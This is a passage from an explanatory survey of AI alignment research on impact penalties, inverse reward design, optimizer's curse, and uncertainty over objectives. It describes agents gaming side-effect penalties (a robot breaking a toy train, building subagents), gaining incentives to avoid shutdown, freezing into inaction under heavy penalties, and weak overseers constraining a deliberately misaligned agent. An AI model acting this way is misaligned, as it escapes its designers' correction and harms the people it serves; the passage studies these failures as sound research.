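Surprisingly, one meaningless auxiliary goal was enough. Turner and colleagues suggest that destroying patterns makes most goals harder, so almost any single goal can be used to detect the damage. But an equally meaningless goal, a random function of the agent's view, worked well on only the last task. Results also varied between sets of levels. In a separate series of runs on the first task, the penalized agent had just over half the side effects of the unpenalized agent, instead of 28%. Most agents also faced only the levels they had trained on.

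Penalizing an agent for any difference from the starting state led to fewer side effects than AUP on the second and third tasks, though it reduced the reward. Little changed by itself in these tasks, so this penalty measured nearly the same thing as the researchers' score. When yellow cells appeared at random, the agent with this penalty wandered about and usually earned no reward.

Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adapted AUP to language model agents. In place of auxiliary goals, they use a group of *overseers*, which can be smaller models or simple rules. Each overseer $q_i$ gives a score to every action the agent is considering and to a safe default action $a_0$, such as doing nothing or leaving the decision to someone else. The agent then picks the action with the highest value of

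$$U(s,a) - \lambda_t \sum_i \left|q_i(s,a) - q_i(s,a_0)\right|$$

The designer doesn't have to guess the weight. After each action, the system checks whether something bad happened, and sets

$$\lambda_{t+1} = \lambda_t + \eta(\ell_t - \alpha)$$

where $\ell_t$ is the size of the loss, $\eta$ is a step size and $\alpha$ is the rate of losses that the designer will accept. With $\alpha$ at 5%, a violation ($\ell_t = 1$) raises the weight by $0.95\eta$ and a safe action lowers it by $0.05\eta$. It therefore takes 19 safe actions to cancel out one violation, which keeps the long-run rate at about one in twenty.

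Overman and Bayati report that weak overseers constrained a stronger, deliberately misaligned agent on programming tasks from a modified version of the benchmark SWE-bench. On MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games, the method substantially reduced ethical violations while preserving reward. In both cases, the rate of violations closely matched the target.

These tests are more realistic than moving cells around a grid. But the method adjusts the weight in response to observed violations, so it suits frequent, recoverable mistakes better than a disaster that can happen only once. It also still requires knowledge of human preferences, because the overseers can check whether an action is safe, follows conventions or goes beyond the task only if somebody knows what those things mean.

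### Changes that people want

Most impact measures treat good and bad changes alike. They would penalize an agent that removed carbon dioxide from the air while doing its job, even if it had found a free way to do so. Lindner and colleagues accept that very good surprises may be unlikely but think designers shouldn't ignore them.

Because the penalty doesn't distinguish good effects from bad ones, an agent can also keep its penalty low while doing serious harm. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI that runs a chemical plant and is penalized for each tonne of waste. Suppose one reaction releases ten tonnes of oxygen, and another makes the same amount of product but releases one tonne of poison. If the penalty has any positive weight, the AI will choose the reaction that releases poison, unless the weight is large enough to make it close the plant.

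*Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) describes an experiment in which a robot was penalized for differences from the starting state. A toy train was running round a track, so its position kept changing. The robot immediately broke the train, which kept it in one place.

More capable agents may find subtler ways to do this. The AUP penalty measures only what the agent itself could achieve. If the agent built a second machine that pursued its goal while keeping the agent's own abilities unchanged, the two could change the world a great deal with little penalty. Armstrong examined this problem of *subagents* in 2020.

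*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) instead gives the agent a bonus for keeping possible future tasks achievable. This bonus lets the robot close the front door behind it. The designer also rewards every state in which the task is complete, so that the robot doesn't put the rescued vase back on the belt. Lindner and colleagues object that this gives the agent a new reason to avoid being switched off, because it keeps earning rewards after it has finished. They add that many tasks are never complete.

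### Setting the weight

A common suggestion is to start with a very large weight on the penalty, so that the agent does nothing, and reduce it until the agent does something useful. Lindner and colleagues warn that the agent may go straight from inaction to unsafe behaviour, and cite Armstrong and Levinstein's observation that the range of useful weights can be very small.

There may be no useful value for the weight $\lambda$. Suppose a safe plan has a reward of 10 and a measured impact of 4, while a harmful shortcut has a reward of 12 and an impact of 4.5. The agent would prefer the safe plan only if $\lambda$ were above 4. But it prefers doing nothing to either plan once $\lambda$ is above about 2.7, so it never chooses the safe plan. If a designer gradually lowered the weight, the agent would switch from doing nothing to taking the shortcut.

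A penalty on side effects is most likely to discourage an agent from acting at all when the measure picks up a lot of harmless change. In a chaotic world, ordinary movement eventually alters the weather. An agent that predicts consequences well will count those changes in its penalty, so better prediction makes it less willing to do anything. Armstrong and Levinstein suggested describing the world in coarser terms, or comparing the probabilities of outcomes with and without the agent's actions instead of comparing two exact histories.

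In SafeLife, the AUP agent worked well with a final penalty weight of 0.1, became more conservative at 0.5 and stopped moving at larger values. *RLVP* (2026) studies penalties for breaking rules that a program can check, which are not impact measures, and finds an extreme form of the same problem. Agents trained on the penalty alone did not complete the task in any run.

### Treating the stated reward as evidence

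An agent can also be cautious because it is unsure what its designer meant. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli, Russell and colleagues, 2017) develops this idea. In its example, a designer named Alice writes a reward function for a robot that will cross grass and dirt to reach a target. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never thought about. If it takes the stated reward literally, it may drive through the lava.

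Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot treat Alice's reward function as evidence about what she wants, in the same way that an assistance game treats behaviour as evidence. They assume she chose a function that worked well in the environment she had in mind. If $w^*$ is the true reward and $\tilde{w}$ is the one she wrote down,

$$P(\tilde{w} \mid w^*) \propto e^{\beta V(\tilde{w},\, w^*)}$$

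where $V(\tilde{w}, w^*)$ is how much true reward the robot would earn in the training environment by following $\tilde{w}$, and $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at writing reward functions. The robot combines this with a prior and gets a probability distribution over true rewards. Since the training environment had no lava, Alice's choice provides no evidence about lava, and the robot stays as uncertain about it as its prior was.

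Uncertainty alone wouldn't make the robot cautious, as the three plans earlier showed, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues replace expected utility maximization with a worst-case rule. Their robot samples some likely reward functions and picks the path whose lowest score across them is highest. Suppose lava might be worth −10, 0 or 10, with equal probability, and crossing it saves 2 points. An expected utility maximizer would cross because it gains 2 points on average, but this robot goes round because crossing could lose 8 points.

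A worst-case rule needs a reference point. Suppose route A is worth 10 under one hypothesis and 4 under another, while route B is worth 2 under the first and 5 under the second. The worst cases are 4 for A and 2 for B, so the robot takes A. If we measure everything relative to B, A is worth 8 or −1 and B is always worth 0, so the robot takes B, even though Alice's preferences haven't changed. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried several reference points. One was the robot's initial state, which encourages it to stay where it is when it is very unsure. The average of what the robot would encounter in the training environment worked best. The designer of an uncertain robot thus has to choose something much like the baseline of an impact penalty.

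In the experiments, the training maps were 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava. The researchers counted how often each robot entered the lava. In the simplest version, the robot had a sensor that could identify lava. In another, one sensor registered lava as the target and a second registered it as grass. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava in both versions, and in the two-sensor version it went to a target that both sensors identified as one.

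Two harder versions gave the robot only 50 raw measurements of each square. The robot still avoided lava fairly well when Alice's reward was a simple function of those measurements. All the robots did much worse when a classifier had first labelled each square as grass, dirt or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The robot avoids unfamiliar things even when they are good, such as the giant pot of gold in the paper's example. The method also assumes that the stated reward produces good behaviour in training, so, as Krakovna and colleagues note, it can't prevent side effects from a reward that was already wrong in training. And if none of the robot's hypotheses is close to the true reward, the worst of them may not be bad enough to make it careful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that the robot will eventually have to ask Alice questions, which would bring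 it closer to the machine Russell describes.

### What the state of the world reveals

An impact penalty usually helps because people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so a random change is more likely to do harm than good. Shah and colleagues infer people's preferences directly from that arrangement. If Alice has lived in a room for a while and the vase in the middle is still intact, she has probably been walking round it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) gives a similar example, in which a robot can infer from a carpet nobody has walked on that it should keep off too.

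The robot considers every past that could have led to the present state $s_0$ and asks how probable that state would be if Alice had reward function $\theta$:

$$P(s_0 \mid \theta) = \sum_{\text{pasts ending in } s_0} P(\text{past} \mid \theta)$$

Suppose the robot initially thinks Alice is equally likely to care or not care about the vase. If she didn't care, she would walk through it on half her trips across the room. If the vase is still intact after one trip, the probability that she cares rises to 67%, and after five trips it rises to 97%.

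Shah and colleagues compared this method with impact penalties in several small worlds:

| World | Stated reward only | Penalty on differences from the start | Relative reachability | Inferring from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase in the way | Failed | Passed | Passed | Passed |
| Moving toy train | Failed | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Apples in a basket, no stated task | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
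| Train needs a battery, task mentions it | Passed | Passed if the weight was small | Passed if the weight was small | Passed |
| Train needs a battery, task doesn't mention it | Failed | Failed | Failed | Passed |
| Vase that Alice never went near | Failed | Passed | Passed | Failed |

The robot that inferred preferences did things that no impact penalty would encourage. It picked more apples after seeing some in a basket, and it used a battery to keep the train running after seeing that someone had done so. It also wrongly concluded that Alice disliked batteries, because a dislike of batteries would have left almost the same evidence as a desire for a working train.

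In the last world, the vase was nowhere near Alice's route, so it would have been intact whether or not she cared about it. In our calculation, the probability that she cares would stay at 50%. But the robot in the experiment acted on a single best estimate of her preferences, which gave vases almost no importance, and it walked through the vase. A robot that kept the 50% probability and maximized expected utility would go around the vase if breaking it mattered enough, but only because its prior allowed for people who like vases and not for people who want them broken.

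The method makes strong assumptions. The robot must know how its world works and have an accurate model of how Alice acts, and the designer must have listed the features that might matter. In the tests in the table, the robot also knew where Alice had started. Shah and colleagues call some of these assumptions unrealistic. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) relaxed them by training neural networks to find useful features and reconstruct earlier actions. The system could reproduce a skill in a physics simulator after seeing a single state from an expert's performance. That is impressive, but a state produced by an expert at one skill is much easier to interpret than the state of a house where several people live.

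### What each method needs from the designer

| Method | What the designer has to supply |
|---|---|
| Relative reachability | A safe baseline, a weight, and a way to tell which states the agent can reach |
| AUP | A safe baseline, a weight, and auxiliary goals, which may be random |
| Overman and Bayati's method | A safe default action, overseers, an acceptable rate of violations, and a way to detect violations |
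| Inverse Reward Design | A reward that works in training, the environment it was meant for, a prior over rewards, and a reference point for the worst case |
| Inferring from the state of the world | A model of the world and of the people in it, features that might matter, and a weight for combining the result with the stated task |

Impact penalties need the least information about human preferences, and they protected the vase that Alice never went near, which a robot relying on evidence about her failed to protect. But they still depend on preferences, because someone has to decide which baseline is safe, whether a tonne of oxygen should count the same as a tonne of poison, and how much change is acceptable for the sake of the task. Lindner and colleagues argue that current measures will need some notion of which changes are good, and that specifying one brings back the original difficulty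 of writing a correct reward function. *Low impact agency* (2023) finds that even defining low impact still poses many theoretical problems.

A penalty and an uncertain objective can also work together. Lindner and colleagues suggest that an agent could treat a large penalty as a sign to ask its designer for advice. In the world where the task doesn't mention the train, a robot could then ask whether it may use a battery, instead of letting the train stop.

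## Is it safe to maximize hard over a mixture of possible objectives?

Once Russell's machine can learn nothing more about its objective, it maximizes the average of the possible objectives. If every hypothesis in the mixture is slightly wrong, the average will probably be slightly wrong too, and hard optimization may find the plans where the average is most wrong. Stuart Armstrong thinks a good enough mixture avoids this problem. Abram Demski, another alignment researcher, thinks it works only under assumptions that real machines are unlikely to meet. A result from decision analysis helps clarify their disagreement.

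### The optimizer's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimated value should expect disappointment, even if each estimate is right on average. Suppose three investments are all worth exactly 0, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. An investor who picks the highest estimate will, on average, expect 0.85 and get 0. With ten investments the gap grows to 1.54, because there are more chances of a large overestimate.

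The proof is short. Let $V_i$ be the estimate for option $i$ and $\mu_i$ its true value. If the investor picks option $p$ and the truly best option is $b$, then

$$V_p - \mu_p \;\geq\; V_b - \mu_b$$

because $p$ has at least as high an estimate as $b$, and $b$ has at least as high a true value as $p$. The right-hand side averages zero, so the average disappointment on the left can't be negative.

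The effect is smaller when the options' true values differ. If the three true values are −1, 0 and 1, the investor picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment is 0.54. The original paper gave 0.22 for this case, but Smith and Winkler published a correction in 2007 that attributed the figure to a mistake in their simulation.

Their remedy is to start with a prior over the true values, update it on the estimates, and choose the option with the highest posterior mean. A posterior mean is the average true value given all the estimates, and choosing the highest one adds no new information. So if the prior is right, then on average the chosen option is worth what the investor expects.

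Often this only lowers the investor's expectations, but it can also change the choice. A reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* gives an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One is accurately labeled 50. Each of the other nine holds 45 coins, but its label is 45 plus the difference between the rolls of two twenty-sided dice. The highest of these nine labels is 60, so anyone who trusts the labels takes that box and gets 45 coins instead of 50.

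We can estimate a prior from the nine labels. The dice alone would give the labels a variance of 66.5, and the actual variance is 71.5, so nearly all the variation is noise. The box labelled 60 therefore probably holds about 49 coins, and the box with exactly 50 is better. Statisticians call this kind of method *hierarchical Bayes*. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, mentions that Smith and Winkler used it, and that the blogger and a co-author did too in a similar paper a year later.

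But someone who was sure in advance that the boxes differed widely, with a standard deviation of ten coins, would value the box labelled 60 at about 55 and take it. So a broad prior is not always cautious. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, asks of the probability distributions in Smith and Winkler's remedy, "where do you get these pdf's?" Someone choosing among nine similar boxes can estimate them mostly from the labels, but a machine considering a plan unlike any that people have tried has much less evidence to use.

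### How a wrong prior brings the problem back

A team at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme, studied this in 2023. The *AISC team report* calls the version of Goodhart's law that the optimizer's curse describes *regressional Goodhart*. In this version, selection favours options whose scores are too high because of ordinary errors. The team proved that an agent with correct beliefs avoids this problem by maximizing expected true utility given the proxy scores. The chosen action can still turn out badly, but the agent's estimate of its utility is right on average.

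The team then tried several kinds of error, including a toy case in which the typical size of the error varied from action to action. In that case, the actions with the highest expected true value had fairly modest proxy scores, and actions with extreme scores were expected to be little better than average.

A simpler example of our own shows why. Suppose the true values of a machine's plans have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The machine's method for scoring plans has a typical error of 0.5 for 99% of them, but it breaks down for the other 1%, where the typical error is 10. All the distributions are normal.

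| Score of the plan | Expected true value | Expected true value if the machine assumes the method never breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.59 | 1.6 |
| 3 | 2.31 | 2.4 |
| 4 | 1.98 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 0.22 | 4.0 |
| 8 | 0.08 | 6.4 |

A machine whose prior accounts for the breakdowns picks the plan that scores 3, without being told to avoid extremes, because a score of 8 almost certainly means the method has failed. If the prior leaves out the breakdowns, the machine picks the plan that scores 8, expecting 6.4 but getting 0.08. Both machines update by Bayes' theorem and maximize expected utility, and their priors differ only on one plan in a hundred.

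This also explains why a true score can fall as selection gets stronger. If all the errors came from the same normal distribution, choosing from more options would increase disappointment but never make the choice worse on average. In a test described in *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026), a learned verifier picked the best of $N$ answers. The true score peaked when $N$ was about 512 and had fallen to 0.10 by 2,048. When the researchers selected answers by running them instead, the score kept rising, to 0.83.

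The camp team calls the effect of a wrong prior a *second-level* Goodhart's law. An agent that can't calculate the ideal expected utility has to maximize an estimate of it, and this estimate is a new proxy. The team hoped that Bayesian reasoning would still reduce the damage, but doubted that it would help to add further levels, in which the agent has beliefs about how wrong its beliefs are. They turned to methods that limit optimization, and hadn't finished testing them when they wrote their report.

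### Armstrong's case for the mixture

In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart*, Armstrong accepts that Goodhart's law will always be a problem if the mixture leaves out something important. He considers a machine that knows everything that might matter but not which of those things really do. He sorts the things that might matter into goods that people would trade against each other, goods that may be necessary (such as the existence of conscious minds), and goods that it would be disastrous to let fall below some level.

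Suppose the machine knows that two of the ten goods on a list are necessary, but not which two. Each then has a one in five chance of being necessary, so losing any one of them cuts the machine's expected utility by a fifth. This gives the machine a strong reason to protect all ten. Armstrong argues that a designer can get the numbers somewhat wrong without much harm, but must not leave a good off the list or put a necessary one among the tradeable ones.

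The main alternative is a worst-case rule, like the one that kept the robot out of the lava. Armstrong objects that this rule doesn't account for how much a loss matters. If one necessary good is already gone, an agent following the rule would give up nearly all the tradeable goods for a tiny chance of recovering it.

Armstrong's general argument is that anyone who prefers a worst-case rule must have a reason, such as a kind of disaster that the mixture leaves out. The designer can then estimate how bad that disaster would be and what would be worth giving up to avoid it, and add this to the mixture. Maximizing over the improved mixture protects against the disaster while still allowing trade-offs between that protection and other gains. Armstrong describes this argument as not fully proven.

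One reader objected that maximizing expected utility fails against an opponent. For example, a vehicle has to take one of two roads, and an enemy who can predict its choice has one landmine. Any fixed choice leads to the mine every time, while tossing a coin avoids it half the time. This problem requires game theory, and the solution involves planning for the worst place the enemy could put the mine.

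### Demski's reply

In *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), Demski had objected to earlier versions of Armstrong's argument. If it is dangerous to optimize a function that is only roughly right, he sees no reason why it should be safe to optimize a weighted average of such functions, since the average is also only roughly right. The average may be more accurate and so withstand more optimization, but he expects it to fail eventually, and about as badly.

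Averaging does encourage a machine to hedge, but Demski considers this incentive weak. Suppose a machine thinks three utility functions are equally likely and has to choose between two plans:

| | $U_1$ | $U_2$ | $U_3$ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan X | 10 | 10 | −15 | 1.67 |
| Plan Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The machine picks X, which is ruinous if $U_3$ is the true function. Assigning $U_3$ a third of the probability did not prevent this choice, which supports Demski's argument.

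If plan X instead destroys something vital according to $U_3$, so that it scores −100 there, its average falls to −26.7 and the machine picks Y. This supports Armstrong's reply to Demski that the true function probably has steep losses when a key good disappears, and that a machine that takes this into account will limit the damage. With a score of −100, the machine chooses Y as long as it gives $U_3$ a probability above about 8%. With a score of −15, that probability would have to be above 36%.

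The result depends on the designer scoring the loss roughly right. At equal probabilities, the machine switches from X to Y only when that score falls below −17. The result also depends on the scale. If the designer rescaled each function to run from 0 to 1 across just these two plans, −15 and −100 would both become 0, and the machine would pick X in either case.

Demski calculates that the true function is guaranteed some influence on the choice of plan only if its probability is above one half. Suppose each function scores plans from 0 to 1, and the true function has probability $w$. A plan that is the worst possible for the true function and the best possible for all the others has an average score of $1-w$. A plan that is the best for the true function and the worst for the others has an average score of $w$, which is lower if $w$ is below one half.

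He adds that real cases should be better than this, because the hypotheses a machine gives significant weight will all fit the same evidence about people and so will agree about a lot. That should make it fairly hard to do very badly by one while doing well by the rest, though Demski doubts that this is enough by itself.

A hypothesis's weight sets the rate at which the machine trades it against the others, but doesn't guarantee it a share of the resources. The office robot that gave paperclips a 60% chance and staples a 40% chance made only paperclips, because each extra item was worth as much as the last. If the value of each good were the logarithm of its quantity, and the robot had enough metal for 100 items, the best plan would be 60 paperclips and 40 staples. The logarithm falls without limit as the quantity approaches zero, so this is an extreme form of Armstrong's steep losses. Whether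 a minority hypothesis gets any resources depends much more on the shape of the utility functions than on the uncertainty.

### Realizability

The argument for the mixture also depends on *realizability*, the assumption that the machine gives positive probability to the true hypothesis. Demski thinks this assumption is unrealistic, because the machine is a small part of the world it has to model, and the world is more complicated than any distribution it could use. If the assumption fails, more evidence may not help, and the machine's beliefs may swing back and forth without settling.

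Demski would prefer *calibration*, which means that nobody could improve the machine's estimates by systematically raising or lowering them according to how high they are. If its high estimates have often turned out too high, the machine should lower them, even if none of its hypotheses explains why. Calibration would help with the optimizer's curse, but not much with extreme plans, because the machine has little or no data on how such plans turn out.

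Armstrong agrees that the argument needs realizability, but thinks he can get it by construction. He defines a person's preferences as the output of a particular procedure, so the right answer is among the hypotheses if the set of possible outputs is large enough. This moves the problem to the choice of procedure, because one that left out something people care about would formally satisfy realizability and still produce a machine that neglected that thing.

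### Omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* shows how such an omission can cause harm. In its main example, a recommender system affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. People value the sum of the four scores, but the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. The system maximizes the first two because the designers can measure those most easily.

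Suppose, using our own numbers, that revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two scores start at 7, for a total of 16. At first the system raises the total, because increasing revenue and engagement from such low levels adds more than it takes from the other two scores. The total peaks at 20, when all four scores are 5. But the system continues until revenue and engagement are about 7.1 and the other two are 0, for a total of about 14.1, which is worse than where it started.

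Being unsure how much revenue and engagement matter wouldn't help the system, because any average of functions that ignore well-being also ignores well-being.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that people can do better by changing the objective while the system runs. At each step, people tell the system to optimize the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources those attributes use. In the example, they have it optimize revenue and engagement until all four scores are equal, then tell it to stop. The guarantee requires that the system move slowly compared with how often people update the objective, never sacrifice one attribute without improving another, and not prevent the updates.

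The result is stronger if the system can also limit side effects by holding every unmentioned attribute constant. People can then give it the most and least important attributes at each step, and it eventually reaches the best possible state. With the numbers above, it would first trade diversity for revenue until both were 5, then do the same with well-being and engagement, for a total of 20. People still need to know what matters to them at the margin, but they never have to write down the whole utility function.

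### Worst-case and pessimistic rules

A designer who plans for the worst case can end up with a system that is perfectly safe but useless. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that unless the designer can assume that the system never wastes anything, the strategy with the best guarantee is to switch it off immediately. Otherwise, it might destroy a huge amount of some attribute missing from its objective for a tiny gain in one that is included.

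Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, propose a milder rule. Their agent is uncertain about how the world works, including which actions lead to reward. It works as follows:

1. The agent ranks its models of the world by posterior probability.
2. It keeps the most probable ones until together they have more than a fraction $\beta$ of the probability, say 95%.
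3. It finds the policy whose expected reward is highest under the worst of these models.
4. If a mentor, such as a trusted person, might do noticeably better than this worst case, the agent sometimes lets the mentor act instead.

A pessimistic agent avoids anything new, so it needs the mentor to show it what is safe. Cohen and Hutter prove that it eventually does at least as well as the mentor, while the probability of deferring tends to zero. They also prove that for any event in a broad class, a designer can choose the models and $\beta$ so that, with high probability, the agent never causes that event unless it has already happened. The designer doesn't have to describe the event or even think of it. The proofs assume realizability, meaning that the true model is in the agent's set. This assumption is much weaker if the set includes every computable model, but then no computer could run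 the exact agent.

With $\beta$ at 95%, this rule keeps all three functions and picks plan Y over plan X. But such pessimism isn't always more cautious than averaging. Suppose $U_3$ has a probability of only 4%, $U_1$ and $U_2$ have 48% each, and plan X is worth −1,000 under $U_3$. The first two functions cover 96% of the probability, so the pessimistic agent ignores $U_3$ and picks X. A machine that averages values X at −30.4 and picks Y. A designer worried about unlikely disasters would have to set $\beta$ much higher, and the agent would then also take many implausible hypotheses seriously.

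Developers of language models face a similar choice when they train several reward models and have to combine their scores. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual rules are special cases of one formula. If $r$ is the uncertain reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the KL penalty, the cautious value of an answer is

$$\tilde{r} = -\beta \log \mathbb{E}\left[e^{-r/\beta}\right]$$

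A very large $\beta$ gives the plain average, and a $\beta$ close to zero gives the worst case. Plan X averages 1.67 and has a worst case of −15. With $\beta = 10$, the formula gives −5.5.

Hahami and colleagues get this formula by imagining an adversary who can shift the machine's beliefs towards lower rewards but is penalized for doing so. Without the adversary, their Bayesian derivation reverses both minus signs, so uncertainty *raises* the value of plan X to 6.3. That derivation treats $e^{r/\beta}$ as a probability of success, which favours gambles. A machine that maximizes expected reward with a KL penalty would instead use the average reward. In both cases, the designer has to add the caution separately.

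*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) proves for a simple case that picking the best of $N$ answers by a cautious estimate gives better results than using the raw learned reward, by a margin that grows with $N$. But Hahami and colleagues warn that a correction based on disagreement between reward models is useful only if the models disagree where they are likely to be wrong, and models with similar training can all make the same mistake.

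### Setting the limit by the proxy's reliability

The plan-scoring example shows that uncertainty alone can sometimes limit optimization. The machine whose model included the breakdowns rejected plans with extreme scores without any extra rule. In that sense Armstrong is right that nothing beats maximizing over a mixture that contains everything we know. But that machine needed a model of how its errors behave at extreme scores, where designers have the least data. Designers are more likely to know how good a proxy is on ordinary plans, because they can check a sample of those.

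A quantilizer can use that knowledge. Suppose the proxy is wrong by an average of at most $k$ on plans from the base distribution. By the quantilizer's bound, its average error on the plans the agent picks is at most $k/q$, so

$$\text{expected true value} \;\geq\; \text{average proxy score of the top } q \;-\; \frac{k}{q}$$

A smaller $q$ raises the first term but also makes the possible error larger. If proxy scores under the base distribution are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the guarantee is $1 - q/2 - k/q$, which is highest when $q = \sqrt{2k}$:

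| Average error $k$ on ordinary plans | Best $q$ | Guaranteed true value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.08 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 0.005 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A quantilizer can safely optimize harder when its designer knows the objective better. Demski finds this property appealing, and it makes him doubt that representing uncertainty could ever justify unlimited optimization. The proxy in the formula can be the average of a mixture of possible objectives. As the machine learns more about people, that average improves and $k$ falls, so the designer can reduce $q$.

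This limit still depends on the worst-case assumption that the errors may be concentrated on whichever plans the agent prefers. A Bayesian who thought the proxy was equally likely to be too high or too low for every plan would choose the plan with the highest score. A designer could therefore use the same measurement of $k$ to justify either a quantilizer or a maximizer, depending on what they believe about plans nobody has checked.

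The measurement can also miss rare disasters. Suppose one ordinary plan in 100,000 has a high proxy score but a true value about 1,000 lower. A check of 1,000 plans would miss such a plan 99% of the time. The designer might then measure $k$ as 0.005 when the true $k$ is 0.015. With $q = 0.1$, the guaranteed value would fall from 0.9 to 0.8.

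## What if human values are not a utility function?

The case for maximizing over a mixture of utility functions assumes that one of them could be right. According to the *wrong model* objection, none of them could be. *The Specification Trap* (Spizzirri, 2026) applies this objection to Russell's approach. An assistance game can represent doubt about which utility function a person has, but not doubt about whether they have one. The formula for expected utility requires a number $U_\theta(o)$ for every hypothesis, so "this person has no utility function" can't be one of the hypotheses.

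Critics also argue that people's behaviour wouldn't reveal a utility function even if they had one, and that a machine serving many people would have to combine functions that may not be comparable.

### Values that people can't rank

The earlier example of someone choosing between a poor democracy and a rich country without political freedom shows what can go wrong. Suppose an adviser program assigns a 55% chance to freedom mattering more to this person, in which case staying in the democracy is worth 10 and leaving is worth 4, and a 45% chance to the reverse. Staying averages 7.3 and leaving 6.7, so the program recommends staying. The person replies that they have thought hard and can't rank the two. Neither hypothesis predicts that answer, so the program may treat it as noise and keep steering them towards a choice they don't prefer.

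Zhi-Xuan and colleagues worry about systems that push people into careers this way, and cite experiments from 2019 and 2023 that found incomplete preferences in people. Spizzirri relies more on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty and equality have no common measure. On Berlin's view, more evidence wouldn't help the program because there is no correct weighting to find.

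One reply is to widen the set of hypotheses. A program could score each option separately for freedom and security, so that staying scores (9, 2) and leaving scores (2, 9). Staying with a pay rise might score (9, 3), which is better than staying without one but still neither better nor worse than leaving.

Spizzirri answers that this only delays the problem. When the machine has to act, it must use hidden weights, choose arbitrarily or ask a person, and asking every time is impractical for a system that makes many decisions. This is a serious problem for a machine that governs a city but a much smaller one for an adviser, which can explain both options and leave the choice to the person, as Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think a good assistant would.

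Many decisions don't raise the problem. When people buy groceries or plan a trip, they can usually trade price against quality, and a single utility function describes their preferences well enough. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept learned reward functions for such tasks, provided the system using them is limited to the task. The hotel robot could therefore treat its owner's preferences as a utility function without much risk, but the same function would be a poor guide to the rest of the owner's life.

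### Values that change

People's preferences sometimes change because they learn something. If someone orders a dish without knowing that it contains nuts, a machine can aim for what they would want if they knew. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues regard this as a partial solution, because people's values can also change for other reasons.

Suppose someone would get 10 units of satisfaction from an evening with a novel and 2 from a gambling game, but after a month of playing they would get 12 from the game. A machine that maximized their future satisfaction would get them to gamble, while one that used only their present preferences would recommend novels. The scores could be the same if the game were opera, but many people would be glad that somebody had introduced them to opera, and few would say the same of gambling. The machine therefore needs some standard besides satisfaction scores for which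 changes in preferences are legitimate.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that interacting with an AI system helps create people's preferences. A system that only tries to satisfy preferences may therefore succeed by changing what people want. Russell lists changing preferences among the open problems for his approach.

A utility function over whole histories could in principle count manipulation as bad. It could also represent the value of keeping a promise, which an ordinary reward function can't do unless the current state records the promise. But functions this flexible are hard to learn. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues give the example of someone who buys ten apples and then two oranges. They may like apples more, or they may have a utility function that assigns 1 to that exact sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else.

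### What behaviour can't reveal

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is worse if people make mistakes. They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns the reward function into behaviour. The planner includes all the person's biases and reasoning errors. An observer sees only the resulting policy:

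$$p(R) = \pi$$

Suppose Alice sets an alarm every night so that she can go running, and sleeps through it every morning. Here are four explanations, each of which can match everything else she does as well:

| How Alice chooses | What she wants | How a robot should help |
|---|---|---|
| She always picks the best option | To stay in bed | Turn off the alarm |
| She chooses fairly well, but badly when tired | To go running | Help her get up |
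| She acts from habit, whatever she wants | Nothing | Anything is equally good |
| She always picks the worst option | The opposite of whatever she does | Stop her doing what she tries to do |

For any reward function, there is a planner that ignores it and produces the observed behaviour, so every reward function is compatible with everything Alice does. Watching her for longer doesn't help, because the proof already assumes that the robot knows what she would do in every situation.

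When explanations fit the data equally well, scientists often prefer the simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this would favour the wrong explanations of Alice's behaviour. A program that describes her behaviour needs only a few extra lines to add "and she always picks the best option" or "and she wants nothing". The sensible explanation also has to specify when she makes mistakes and how large they are, which takes much more code.

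Suppose the sensible explanation needs 1,200 bits and one of the silly ones needs 1,010. Under a prior that halves the probability for every extra bit, the silly explanation starts out $2^{190}$ times as likely. Both predict the same behaviour, so observing that behaviour doesn't change the ratio.

There is also an exact opposite of the sensible explanation. If $-p$ is the planner that treats every reward function as its negative, then

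$$(-p)(-R) = p(R) = \pi$$

This explanation is about as simple as the original. If a robot gave the two explanations equal probability and ruled out all others, every action would have an average utility of zero, and the robot would have no reason to choose one over another.

The proof that the behaviour fits every reward function is rigorous, but Armstrong and Mindermann's claim that sensible explanations are more complex is a conjecture. They support it with evidence that human biases are complicated. For example, irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine, and a full explanation would have to include such details.

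They don't conclude that preferences are unknowable. People often agree about what someone wants and when that person has made a mistake, so they must share assumptions they didn't get from behaviour alone. A machine needs similar *normative assumptions*. The assistance game already contains one in $P(a^H \mid s, \theta)$, its model of how people act. Russell's third principle therefore needs a model of human error as well as human behaviour.

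### Models of human error

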